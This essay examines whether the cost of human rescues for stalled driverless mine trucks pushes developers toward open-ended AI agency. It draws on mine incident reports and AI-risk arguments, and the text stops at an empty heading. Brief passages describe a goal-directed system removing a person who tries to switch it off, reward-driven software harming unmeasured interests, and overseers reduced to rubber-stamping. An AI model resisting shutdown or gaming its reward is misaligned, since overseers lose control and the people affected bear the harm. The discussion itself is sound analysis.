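# Does the cost of rescuing stuck machines push automation toward open-ended agency? Evidence from driverless mines

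## How driverless haulage works and how exceptions reach a person

An autonomous haulage system moves ore and waste rock around an open-pit mine in trucks with nobody in the cab. The system includes the trucks, a digital map of the mine, a wireless network and dispatch software. Mining companies began using the first commercial systems in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for the US mine-safety research agency NIOSH. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident records internationally and found detailed ones only in Australia, which is why much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from there, mostly from the iron ore mines of Western Australia.

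Designers cannot write a response for everything that will happen to a machine in use. A situation they wrote no specific response for is an unforeseen contingency. When a machine cannot continue by its normal rules, it stops, slows down or signals for help, and this event is an exception. A person then has to get it going again, remotely or on the spot. This is a bailout, and it costs money. Some people expect that cost to push developers toward systems that choose their own goals and methods. Driverless haulage has been in commercial use long enough to test that expectation.

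### One rock on a haul road

If a large rock fell off a loaded truck, the next truck along would detect it with lasers and radars and stop, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, an account of a visit to Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine.

The sensors detect that something is in the lane but don't identify it, so a boulder and a harmless hump in the road can produce the same stop. The BBC's reporter watched a couple of trucks stop for nothing more than rough ground. Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 workers at a Western Australian mine for *From truck driver to systems engineer*, and some wished the trucks could classify objects instead of waiting for a person to do it.

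The control room display now shows the truck as stationary. The controller, who supervises a group of driverless trucks and handles their exceptions, opens a status page to find out why. If the cause is an obstacle, someone has to inspect it. Often a nearby worker gets a radio call and drives over to look, though staff can clear some false alarms from a screen. If the obstacle is real, someone moves it. Then the controller clears it in the system and the truck continues its trip.

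Meanwhile, the trucks behind queue because they can't drive around one another unless a person draws a new lane for them. The trucks keep no record of the inspection, and Pascoe's interviewees described going back to the same spot moments later to clear the same thing again. A driver in the cab would have seen the rock and steered around it.

### From the map to the stop

Driverless trucks rely on a digital map of the mine. *Autonomous haulage system*, by the manufacturer Komatsu, describes a system in which each truck's controls store a detailed map of the haul roads, loading areas, dumps, and refuelling and maintenance areas, and GPS locates the truck on it. The roads on this map consist of lanes, and a truck cannot move without a valid lane.

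This makes the trucks predictable as long as the map matches the ground. One night in August 2014, at BHP's Jimblebar mine, the control system contained an intersection and a turning loop that nobody had marked on the ground. A control room operator directed a truck to turn right into the loop to get under an excavator's bucket, just as a water cart (a tanker that wets the roads) was coming the other way. The cart's driver did not know the truck's path. According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* from WorkSafe Western Australia, the state's safety regulator, the truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the cart and could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries.

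Dispatch software gives each truck its destination. Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* describes Komatsu's system as having separate components for driving and dispatch, with FrontRunner guiding the trucks and Dispatch managing the fleet. Once a truck has tipped its load, the software generates the next assignment from goals that staff have entered. Without those goals, it would send trucks to whichever excavator was moving the most rock, and staff sometimes lock trucks to one area to prevent this. At the loading point, the excavator operator marks a virtual spot with the bucket and presses a joystick button to let the truck in.

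While the truck travels, the system reserves the stretch of road immediately ahead of it, called the permission line. Screens in the staffed vehicles display every truck's permission line, so drivers can see where the trucks are about to go. The BBC's reporter was alarmed by a truck approaching from a side road, but realised afterwards that the screen had already shown it turning away. If a staffed vehicle strays into a truck's permission line, the truck brakes.

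For that to work well, the system needs the staffed vehicle's position, which the vehicle broadcasts. Before the BBC's party went through the gate into the autonomous zone, their driver logged on and a controller confirmed over the radio that the vehicle was visible. The system then drew a virtual bubble around it, and the trucks slowed or stopped to keep clear. A vehicle that has not yet started broadcasting has no bubble. In October 2018 a worker restarted a stopped truck by hand and drove it up a ramp into the path of a passing truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick explain that the restarted truck was not yet broadcasting its position and that nothing in the cab warned the driver. They count the collision among accidents in which no single component had failed.

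All of this traffic runs over the wireless network, and a truck that loses its connection stops at once. This is consistent with *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a Department of Mines and Petroleum code of practice under which a system should shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails.

So a truck generally responds to trouble by stopping, whether the trouble is a rock, a water cart or a dead radio link. Stopping works without any understanding of what has gone wrong, so it covers many problems that nobody foresaw. But the stopped truck blocks a road, and a person has to work out what went wrong.

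### Exception mode and suspension

A stationary truck may not be safe to approach. A truck in exception mode has all its brakes on because of some condition and may drive off by itself when that condition clears, whereas a suspended truck stays put until a person releases it. From a distance, the two look much alike except for the lights that show their mode.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a recovery that began after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed and two driverless trucks stopped. The trucks were still connected, but other vehicles nearby had dropped off the network, and the system was keeping the trucks away from those vehicles' safety bubbles. Staff believed that the trucks themselves had lost communications and could not resume. Two workers went out to board them and drive them by hand, and staff began deactivating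 the vehicles in the area, as instructed. When they switched off the last vehicle that had lost communications, its bubble disappeared, and both trucks resumed their last command, sounded two blasts of the horn and moved forward. One worker got into the cab of one truck and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The regulator's list of causes includes the workers' failure to check the mode lights and earlier communication faults, which may have made people less alert to the danger. A similar incident followed a loss of communications at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. Mining Monthly reported that an excavator operator left the cab during the outage and was on the way back when the link returned. The truck waiting to load started reversing and hit the excavator. Nobody was hurt.

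In these cases, a bailout takes more than pressing a button, because someone has to work out why the truck stopped before anyone can restart it safely. The cause may be in a different vehicle.

### The work left for people

The controller does much of that investigation. Rio Tinto's controllers supervise trucks at many sites from a remote operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 km south of the mines. There is roughly one controller for every 25 trucks, a ratio that one of Pascoe's interviewees also gave. Besides dealing with obstacles, a controller handles full dumps (a truck cannot choose a new one itself if the plan runs out), sends trucks away from an excavator that has broken down, and passes messages between the field, the maintenance crew and the processing plant. The job is demanding, and the strain causes problems of its own.

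The builder keeps the digital map up to date as excavators and dozers change the shape of the pit. Staff drive around the new edges with surveying equipment and upload the result, which the builder turns into lanes and dumping spots. How much labour this takes depends on the type of digging. In a drop cut, where an excavator works down into a confined space, the early trucks could not turn around and back up to the bucket. One interviewee remembered builders spending 12 hours at a stretch doing little but adjusting lanes and loading points by hand.

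Field staff do the physical work and watch for hazards the trucks miss. They recover trucks that have broken down or lost the network by climbing in, switching to manual and driving them off the haul road. They also pile up earth banks behind trucks that have broken down on a ramp. The trucks in Pascoe's study could not identify potholes, so people set speed limits over bad patches. One worker said, "We are the eyes for them, and the brains for them," and an excavator operator described slowing the trucks down because they would otherwise cross a bumpy floor too fast.

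Information about the trucks and the site is often split between people in different places, however. A controller in Perth can't directly see whether a ramp is wet, and a grader driver may not know why a truck has stopped, because the screens in most field vehicles show little besides lanes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that no one person in the system has all the information needed to keep track of it. Removing the driver also removed a direct view of the road surface. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) found that the most frequent hazard with manually operated trucks was the driver's awareness, while with automated trucks it was the condition of the haul road, including objects on it.

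What strikes me as most telling in the interviews is how much improvisation they contain.

Of the 25 workers, 68% had faced a situation that required thinking outside a procedure. When there was no lane to bring a truck out on, a controller might order it to reverse or to leave forwards. Others restarted a truck's computers, or tried one thing after another until the truck moved, sometimes without learning why it had. Successful workarounds tended to become written procedure later. At this mine, the trucks handled routine work while people did the improvising. The evidence comes from a single mine, and at least some of the interviews date from 2020 or earlier, so particular gaps may have closed since.

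### Fleets in 2025 and 2026

More than 3,800 driverless haul trucks were working at surface mines worldwide in 2025, with more in China than in Australia, according to figures from the data company GlobalData cited in Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite an earlier count of 1,070 trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, which came with a forecast of just over 1,800 by the end of 2025. Different firms produced the two counts, so comparing them gives only a rough growth rate.

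In the Pilbara, the iron ore region of Western Australia, Rio Tinto's truck fleet was more than 90% autonomous by August 2026. Hancock Iron Ore finished converting all 78 trucks at its Roy Hill mine in late 2025, and by November 2026 those trucks had moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). The manufacturer Komatsu had commissioned more than 900 trucks by October 2025, according to its *Loading and haulage solutions*. The Chinese manufacturer CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 by August 2026, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). China therefore has the biggest national fleet, but the detailed evidence about control rooms comes from Australia, and whether Chinese mines handle exceptions in the same way is an open question.

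### Autonomy and open-ended agency

A truck has a lot of autonomy if it works for a long time and over a long distance without human help, for example by shuttling between an excavator and a crusher all night. Autonomy in this sense depends on the surroundings as much as on the software. One of Pascoe's interviewees contrasted nights of non-stop obstacles and recoveries with nights when the roads were in good order, little rock had spilled and there was hardly anything to do, so the same trucks running the same programs were far more autonomous on the quiet nights.

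Open-ended agency is the ability and permission to choose new sub-goals and means, in a domain not fixed in advance, in pursuit of an outcome. For example, a truck might break down and block the ramp. A system with open-ended agency, told to keep the crusher supplied, could send a dozer to cut a bypass, borrow trucks from another pit and postpone that evening's maintenance, even though nobody had listed any of these as options. Good mine supervisors routinely do this kind of thing, but a driverless truck doesn't, however many hours it runs between bailouts.

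The truck is a narrow agent because it acts by itself but only on a fixed task, with a fixed set of actions, in a fixed operating domain (the places, conditions and tasks in which a system is allowed to work). Dispatch software is also a narrow agent, because it chooses among destinations that staff have set up, to meet goals that staff have entered. It is a slightly harder case than the truck because it does choose where trucks go.

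A system can also have open-ended agency but very little autonomy, for example if it has wide freedom to invent plans but needs a person's approval for every step.

### Four responses to a costly exception

If stops like the one at the rock cost a mine enough money, the mine and its suppliers can respond in four ways.

They can change the workplace so that the exception comes up less often. For the rock, that means better roads and less spillage. The 2015 code of practice also advises mines to consider separate roads for staffed light vehicles, and to build roads that meet the requirements of the system's makers. Mines that ignore the trucks' limits on gradient, turning circle and road width risk needless safety stops, but redesigning a pit already in production costs money. E&MJ notes that it can change how much waste rock the mine has to dig out for each tonne of ore.

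They can make human help cheaper. Trucks still stop and a person still deals with them, but that person can do it from a screen in seconds, look after more trucks, or get a clearer display of what went wrong.

They can add a specific skill. A truck that could tell a boulder from a hump would make fewer pointless stops, and a routine for passing a stationary truck would prevent some queues. At the drop cuts, engineers upgraded the system so that trucks could manoeuvre in tighter spaces and reverse up to the excavator, and builders no longer had to guide each one in.

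Or they can give the system more freedom to choose its goals and means. Such a system might respond to the rock by calling out a grader, rearranging the haulage plan for the shift, or doing something no engineer had thought of.

The distinction between adding a skill and widening freedom is the one most likely to cause arguments, because a long enough list of skills can start to look like general competence. As a workable test, a change adds a skill if the designers can still write down the system's task and possible actions in advance, and widens its freedom if the system can now set itself sub-goals that nobody listed.

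All four responses can reduce the number or cost of bailouts, and a mine can use several at once. A falling bailout rate therefore doesn't by itself show that machines are becoming more open-ended, since a freshly graded road would also lower it. The question is whether expensive exceptions lead developers to give their systems more freedom, or whether better workplaces, cheaper help and specific skills lower the cost enough that developers have little reason to.

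## The case that costly human help pushes developers toward agency

Most of the people who expect costly human help to push developers toward open-ended systems are writers on AI risk, and few of them are thinking about mines. They argue roughly that a person in the loop is slow and costs money, most of all in situations nobody planned for. Developers can't write rules for those situations in advance, the argument goes, so they can only do without the person by building a system that works out for itself what to do. Companies that build one would then outcompete companies that keep paying for help.

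### Systems that act and systems that advise

In 2011 the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky called such software a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself.

The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" is figurative, because the pressure Gwern describes acts on the people who build and buy the software. The essay makes an economic argument and an argument about learning, and the two support different conclusions.

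The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. If a step takes a tenth of the total time, doing it instantly raises output by only about a tenth, because the other steps take just as long. As software speeds up everything else, the person increasingly becomes the slow step. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its program becomes. A rival that drops the overseer can win even if its program is worse in most respects other than speed.

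People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where human players team up with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Gwern also expects people to get worse at checking machines, since those who approve a machine's suggestions all day lose the skill to spot a bad one. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was leading the remaining overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them.

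The argument rests on the observation that people want to be at their destination, rather than to have good directions to it. Gwern accepts that regulation, odd local circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there."

The economic argument explains well why mines took the drivers out of their trucks. But a driverless truck is still a narrow agent, even though it acts by itself. The argument gives companies a reason to replace advice with action, but little basis for deciding how wide the range of actions should be. Its strength also depends on how much of the process the person takes up, which is a lot in high-frequency trading and may be very little elsewhere.

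The argument about learning is that systems that can act also become more intelligent. Gwern defines acting broadly, to include choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing, and which examples to study next. On one simple problem that Gwern cites, a learner given random examples needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε, while a learner that chooses its own needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand examples versus ten. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results.

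A system that learns only from records of competent people at work sees few examples of how to recover from the stupidest and most catastrophic mistakes, because competent people avoid making them. In Go, for example, good players abandon a sequence of moves called a ladder when they can see it will fail, so programs trained only on human games can respond to one very badly. Gwern writes that a tool of this kind is "dumb as soon as it goes outside of routine use", whereas a system that learned by trial and error has probably blundered into such situations before. Exceptions come from outside routine use, so a developer who wants fewer rescues has a good reason to train by trial and error, at least in a simulator.

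That still doesn't require open-ended agency. AlphaGo, which can only make legal moves on a board, and a program that can only pick its own training photographs are both narrow agents. To argue for broader agency, Gwern relies in a footnote on a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thinks that a modern economy contains too many kinds of task for anyone to write special-purpose software for each, and that some of the tasks would change before the programmers finished. He therefore sees a great advantage in software that can learn new tasks by itself and even discover tasks that need doing.

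### When the rules run out

Bostrom's point about tasks also applies to surprises within a single task. A general rule can stop a truck, but no rule covers how to resolve a situation nobody foresaw. A person or machine has to decide what happens next, and whoever decides has discretion. Economists studied this problem in human employment long before anyone applied it to AI.

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, compared sales contracts with employment contracts. As Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt summarise the distinction, a sales contract fixes a specific task in advance, while an employment contract lets the employer choose the task later, within limits. For instance (this is not Simon's example), a mine could pay a contractor to grade a particular ramp on Tuesday, or it could hire a grader driver for a year and decide each morning which road to send the driver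 to. The sales contract will do if the mine already knows which ramp will be rough on Tuesday. Otherwise, the right to choose later is worth paying for, and it is worth more the less predictable the roads are. In return, the driver takes the risk of being assigned the nastiest jobs. Simon's model sets out when the employment contract is better and what limits the two sides would rationally put on the employer's authority.

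In Simon's account, the employer holds the discretion, and the worker is useful because they will take instructions that nobody could have written into the contract. This also fairly describes a controller and a driverless truck. Simon therefore supports the premise that someone must hold discretion, but that can be a person in a control room in Perth rather than the machine.

Later work on incomplete contracts offers a reason to give the discretion to the machine. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this work to AI by comparing a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour. Contracts have gaps because the parties can't think of everything, because it costs too much to work out and write down every case, and because courts can't verify some of the conditions that matter. Reward functions have gaps for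 much the same reasons. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving boxes across a room, and one day a vase of water is in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable, however careful the engineers are.

The economics probably comes closest to recommending open-ended agency on the question of who should decide matters that a contract doesn't cover. A standard result is that this authority should go to the party whose decisions, among those no contract can specify, have the bigger effect on joint profit. If that party is the agent, the best solution may be to "sell the firm to the agent", who then keeps the proceeds and so has a strong reason to decide well. For an AI system, the equivalent is to reward it for the wider results of its work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield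 suggest that a social network could reward its photo-tagging system for the size of the network, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity, as well as for accurate tags. A mine that followed this advice would reward its dispatch software for the mine's profit instead of for tonnes moved. The software could then score better by reducing tyre wear, getting a road repaired or moving maintenance to a quieter shift, if it had the freedom to do so.

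Discretion can also move to the machine without anyone choosing to hand it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the capacity to put that choice into practice. A controller who approves plans all day without time to read them has only formal authority, as would Gwern's rubber-stamping drone overseers.

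But the same theory also contains reasons to hold back. One concerns jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on skills such as creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may work better. Dispatch software rewarded for this quarter's profit could similarly damage roads that won't wear out until next year. Selling the firm to the agent works if the reward covers nearly everything the owner cares about, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that designers can write such a reward.

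Another reason is that people often leave gaps in contracts on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to have a court fill the gap. A bailout works in much the same way, since the designer leaves the case open and the controller settles it when it arises. People can also fill a gap permanently, as when workarounds at Pascoe's mine became written procedure. Whether it makes sense to keep a person for this work depends largely on what the person costs, including the time machines spend waiting.

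### A controller near capacity

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many robots one person can manage, a number they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time as how long the person then needs to get it back to its best. If three interactions fit into one period of neglect, a person can manage four robots, because they can attend to three others while ignoring the first.

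As an illustration, suppose that a bailout takes 2 minutes and one controller manages 25 trucks, a ratio close to Rio Tinto's. Neglect time divided by 2 must then equal 24, so each truck has to run alone for 48 minutes between bailouts. Each truck therefore needs help once every 50 minutes. Together the 25 trucks need 30 bailouts an hour, which take the controller the full hour.

Such a controller could keep up only if the trucks stopped in perfect rotation. Crandall and colleagues present the figure as an upper bound for identical robots that don't affect one another. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) argue that interaction time should grow with the number of robots, because the person takes longer to work out which one needs attention and then has to recall what it was doing. This would lower the figure further. They also found that measuring neglect time by leaving a simulated robot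 alone until it failed gave an overestimate, since real users often stepped in earlier.

Real stops bunch together, which a simple queue can represent. Suppose that exceptions reach the controller at random, averaging *a* per hour, and that the controller can deal with *c* per hour, here 30. The average number of trucks standing idle, including the one the controller is working on, is then *a* / (*c* − *a*).

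| Exceptions per hour | Controller's time in use | Trucks idle on average | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 4 | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 | 20 minutes |
| 24, split between two controllers | 40% each | 1.3 in total | 3.3 minutes |

At 24 exceptions an hour, the controller still has 12 free minutes in every hour, but a problem that takes 2 minutes to fix keeps a truck idle for 10 minutes on average. The free minutes come when nothing is wrong, and the controller can't save them for when three trucks stop at once.

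The queueing model leaves a lot out. It treats exceptions as independent, but a single network failure can stop several trucks at once. It assumes that bailouts vary randomly in length around the 2-minute average and that each controller has a separate queue. If the two controllers shared one queue, the average number of idle trucks would drop from 1.3 to just under 1. The model also assumes a fleet so large that idle trucks don't affect how often new exceptions arrive. With only 25 trucks they do, because a stopped truck can't run into a new problem, so the true figures would be lower, especially in the row for 27. The model also ignores trucks stuck behind a stopped one, which would push the figures up.

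Even so, the example supports part of Gwern's argument. If trucks never had to wait for help, the help itself would take up 2 of each truck's 50 minutes, and eliminating bailouts would let the mine haul about 4% more. With 4 of the 25 trucks idle, eliminating bailouts would let it haul about 19% more. Exceptions idle disproportionately more trucks as the controller nears capacity. Cutting exceptions from 27 an hour to 24 gets five trucks moving again, while cutting them from 15 to 12 frees a third of a truck.

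But the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one remedy over another. If a mine has 24 exceptions an hour and an average of 4 idle trucks, it can cut that average to 0.67 either by halving the number of exceptions or by halving the length of a bailout to 1 minute. The result is the same whether better roads, a new skill or more freedom removed the exceptions.

Fan-out has the same property. Doubling neglect time to 96 minutes raises the limit from 25 trucks to 49, and so does halving interaction time. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003), who wanted robots to be "effective servants", advised designers who want one person to control several robots to work on reducing interaction time. They pointed out that a robot that reasons independently may run for longer, but if people have to instruct it in formal logic, the extra effort can cancel the gain.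 Neglect time is also easy to inflate, since a slower robot takes longer to get into trouble.

Cheap remedies also weaken the case that bailout costs lead to agency. If mines try them first, each success leaves less for an expensive, general system to save. Once a cheap remedy has brought the average down to 0.67, eliminating every remaining exception would free only two-thirds of a truck. A defender of the view could answer that companies won't leave a controller half idle. They will add trucks until the controller is busy again, and the pressure will return with the larger fleet.

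### Discretion over means

The main objection is that a system can have a lot of freedom in how it does a job but none over what the job is. A truck that could draw its own lane around a rock would still be driving ore to a crusher on mapped roads. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about people. Someone hired to carry boxes will walk around the vase without being told, because an ordinary contract includes an unwritten duty not to break things. These duties are limited to what is reasonable, so the worker doesn't have to finish the job if the employer locks the door.

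Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, develops the economic side of this objection. She describes a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that would build a vast mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She expects a large class of "weak pseudo-agents" between the two, which make some outcome more likely but don't search for new ways to bring it about. One example is a huge set of if-then rules that reliably tidies a house.

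In her account, companies gain from goal-directed systems because nobody has to translate the objective into instructions, but they lose when they specify the objective slightly wrong and the system pursues it in ways they didn't want. She therefore expects the market to favour a moderate level of agency, well short of the extreme but probably higher than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on outsiders. As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways.

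However, Grace concedes that nobody should expect the house-tidying rules to work reliably in novel circumstances, and many of the hardest bailouts happen in such circumstances. The best reply on behalf of the original view starts from this concession. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that the world keeps throwing wrenches into any long plan. A system that still reaches its target will probably have to be a "robust generalist wrench-remover", able to recognise whatever has gone wrong, deal with it and return to the target. Soares calls this wanting in the behaviourist sense and makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, though nobody says this of an ordinary blender. Soares adds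 that a general ability to remove obstacles would also work on obstacles the designers never meant it to remove, such as a person trying to switch the system off.

The mines provide a good example for Soares. The two trucks that stopped after a wireless trailer failed did so because of other vehicles, so freedom to choose a lane would not have helped them. To resolve that stop by itself, a system would have had to investigate equipment outside its own task and act on what it found. In cases like this, letting a system choose how to do its task also means letting it act outside that task, and the distinction between how it works and what it works on becomes less clear.

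*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with AI agents' scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This finding is preliminary, and the high correlation is less surprising than it looks because better models tend to do better on most tests. The result also concerns adaptability rather than open-ended agency, since a system can adapt while doing a task that someone else has set. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, argues that AI companies build agents because customers and investors want them, and that longer tasks require a system to take more initiative.

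In the comments on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the argument treats two meanings of "want" as one. A system that proposes good strategies for whatever goal is in its prompt, and adapts them to obstacles, meets Soares's definition, but its user can change what it wants by typing a different prompt. Another commenter noted that a chess program plans far ahead but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board.

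Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can fully plan for a chaotic world in advance, because the plan would have to branch for every possible result. The planner therefore has to be present as events unfold. One commenter saw no problem with that, since a person can ask the system for the best next action every time something changes. This works, but it requires a person at every step, which is costly, as the queue of machines waiting for help shows. If software does the asking instead, then the software and the system together pursue a goal, even if the system alone does not.

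Christiano's objection matters a great deal for how dangerous such systems would be, because a goal is much less worrying if the user can replace it. It matters less for whether bailout costs push developers toward open-ended agency, because open-ended agency doesn't require lasting goals. A system told to keep the crusher supplied could invent sub-goals throughout a night shift and drop the whole project when the shift ends.

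Soares's argument lacks evidence about how varied the exceptions are. If most stops have the same few causes, engineers can deal with them one at a time, and the strange cases that remain may be rare enough for a person to handle cheaply. If strange cases are common, or new ones appear faster than engineers can write skills for the old ones, the engineers will never catch up.

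## The case that developers limit surprises or make human help cheaper

A developer who can't write skills for unusual cases fast enough can still change the workplace to limit surprises or make human help cheaper. These two responses compete for the same money, because a mine that can restart a stopped machine remotely in seconds has less reason to resurface the road that caused the stop.

### Building the workplace around the machine

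In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) uses "enveloping" to mean fitting an environment to what a machine can do. A dishwasher, for example, can't recognise a plate. Its designers built a closed box with racks that hold the plates where the water will hit them, rather than a machine that stands at a sink. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, and manufacturers build envelopes on a larger scale when they lay out factories around their robots.

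Floridi argues that drones and driverless vehicles progressed because their surroundings had come to suit them better. While researchers were failing to build machines with real intelligence, he says, everyone else was adapting the world to machines without it. He finds the common assumption that a machine needs real intelligence to cope with a changing and unpredictable world distracting. "It is a sign of intelligence to make stupidity work for you," he writes. His low opinion of machine intelligence has aged badly since 2011, but the point about cost still holds. A firm with a very capable truck may find it cheaper to grade the road than to have the truck reason about potholes.

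A mine owner is unusually well placed to limit surprises. The company decides how wide and steep the roads are, who may drive on them, what equipment each vehicle carries and what training each driver needs. It can turn away any vehicle that doesn't broadcast its position. It also pays for the road work and keeps the savings, whereas a town that rebuilt its streets for a robotaxi firm would pay for work that saved the firm money.

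Enveloping can also protect against contingencies that nobody foresaw. An engineer who writes a skill has to know roughly what the skill is for, whereas a gate and an earth bank keep out lost contractors, stray cattle and things that nobody on the design team thought of. The case for agency relies heavily on the claim that designers can't list every surprise in advance, but that claim has less force against a firm that can shut out surprises without listing them.

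Limiting surprises costs money and inconveniences people. Floridi warns that technologies may "constrain us to adjust to them" because nothing else works as well. Drivers at automated mines already log on at the gate and keep out of the driverless trucks' way. The spending probably gets harder to justify, since a mine will fix its worst roads first and each later improvement will prevent fewer stops.

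Surprises also happen inside a fenced workplace. Rain falls on the haul road, and rocks drop from the trucks' own loads. Adding transmitters, maps and gates prevents some exceptions but creates a few new ones, because the equipment that keeps conditions controlled can itself fail, as the wireless trailer did.

*AI and the path to envelopment* extends Floridi's idea to AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect. It recommends confining them to envelopes, small physical or virtual environments where they can do their job without hurting anyone. The builder of an envelope must first know the system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Most of these are easy to specify for a haul truck, but the functions and boundaries of a system that can take on almost any task are hard to specify, so it is unclear where its envelope should end.

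### Many bounded services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler makes a related case about the software itself in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services. The discussion site LessWrong defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document and driving a particular car on particular streets are both services. Drexler thinks the practical incentives to build a general agent with its own long-running goals are "surprisingly weak", because customers pay for the driving or the translation and no single service needs every ability.

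Drexler's argument is a direct answer to Bostrom's point about the variety of tasks in a modern economy. Drexler agrees that people will want a general ability to produce new services, but he would put that ability in the development process, which AI can increasingly automate, instead of in the product. If a mine needs trucks that can pass a stationary vehicle, an automated development system could design, train and test that skill and send it to the fleet. Each truck would then have one more permitted action but remain as narrow an agent as before.

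Fleets make this faster. Drexler points out that makers of self-driving cars pool the experience of all their vehicles, so a fleet of N vehicles gathers experience N times as fast as one vehicle does, and each bears only 1/N of the cost of learning from it. If an odd event happens to each truck about once in ten years, a maker with 1,000 trucks in service would see it about 100 times a year, which is enough to design and test a response. This weakens Soares's argument, because events that are rare for each truck can be routine for the manufacturer.

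Drexler also argues that optimising a system harder for a bounded task should make it narrower rather than broader, because any computation it spends on something else is waste. This is persuasive for steering a truck, but less so for a task with vague limits, such as keeping the crusher supplied, where thinking about tyres, roads and maintenance might all count as part of the job.

Drexler partly accepts Gwern's argument about speed. He expects competition to push people out of what he calls tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading in milliseconds. But he argues that strategic decisions leave time to think, and that a system good enough to make them well could suggest good options to a person instead. People could also approve in advance a strategy that includes very fast responses. In a mine, braking is tactical and next year's pit design is strategic. Deciding what to do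 with ten trucks while a breakdown blocks the ramp falls somewhere between the two, because the answer becomes less useful with every minute that passes.

He concedes that the same services would make a general agent easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. He sees no clear line between a safe set of services and an unsafe agent, and he worries that services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

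Some of the hardest stops at the mines, such as the one after the wireless failure, pose a further difficulty for Drexler's proposal because no single service covers them. The proposal includes coordination among the services, but a coordinator that can investigate any of them and decide for itself what to change would have a good deal of open-ended agency. So the proposal works best if a person handles these stops, and Drexler does expect systems to ask for human advice. A system could call someone when it predicts that people would care about a decision but can't predict what they would want, and developers could train the whole fleet on the answer.

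The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for specialisation of a different kind. He accepts that agents are useful, that companies will build them, and that people needn't always be in the loop, but he thinks intelligence and agency come from different parts of the system. In 2023 he described models such as GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift", a very large network trained to predict text, with a light adapter that turns it into a chatbot or an agent. The forklift took 99.9% of the computation. Barak thinks this division is hard to avoid, because a model that needs trillions of small corrections can get them from stored data but not by acting and waiting for each result.

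If he is right, a developer who wants a smarter truck can train a better predictor and leave the adapter narrow, without making the truck more agentic, contrary to Gwern's argument about learning. However, developers have since moved a much larger share of their training to trial and error, so the 99.9% describes an earlier generation of models. If agency is a light adapter, it's also easy to add, so a company that has already paid for the forklift needs only a small reason to try a broader adapter.

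### A help desk shared by many workers

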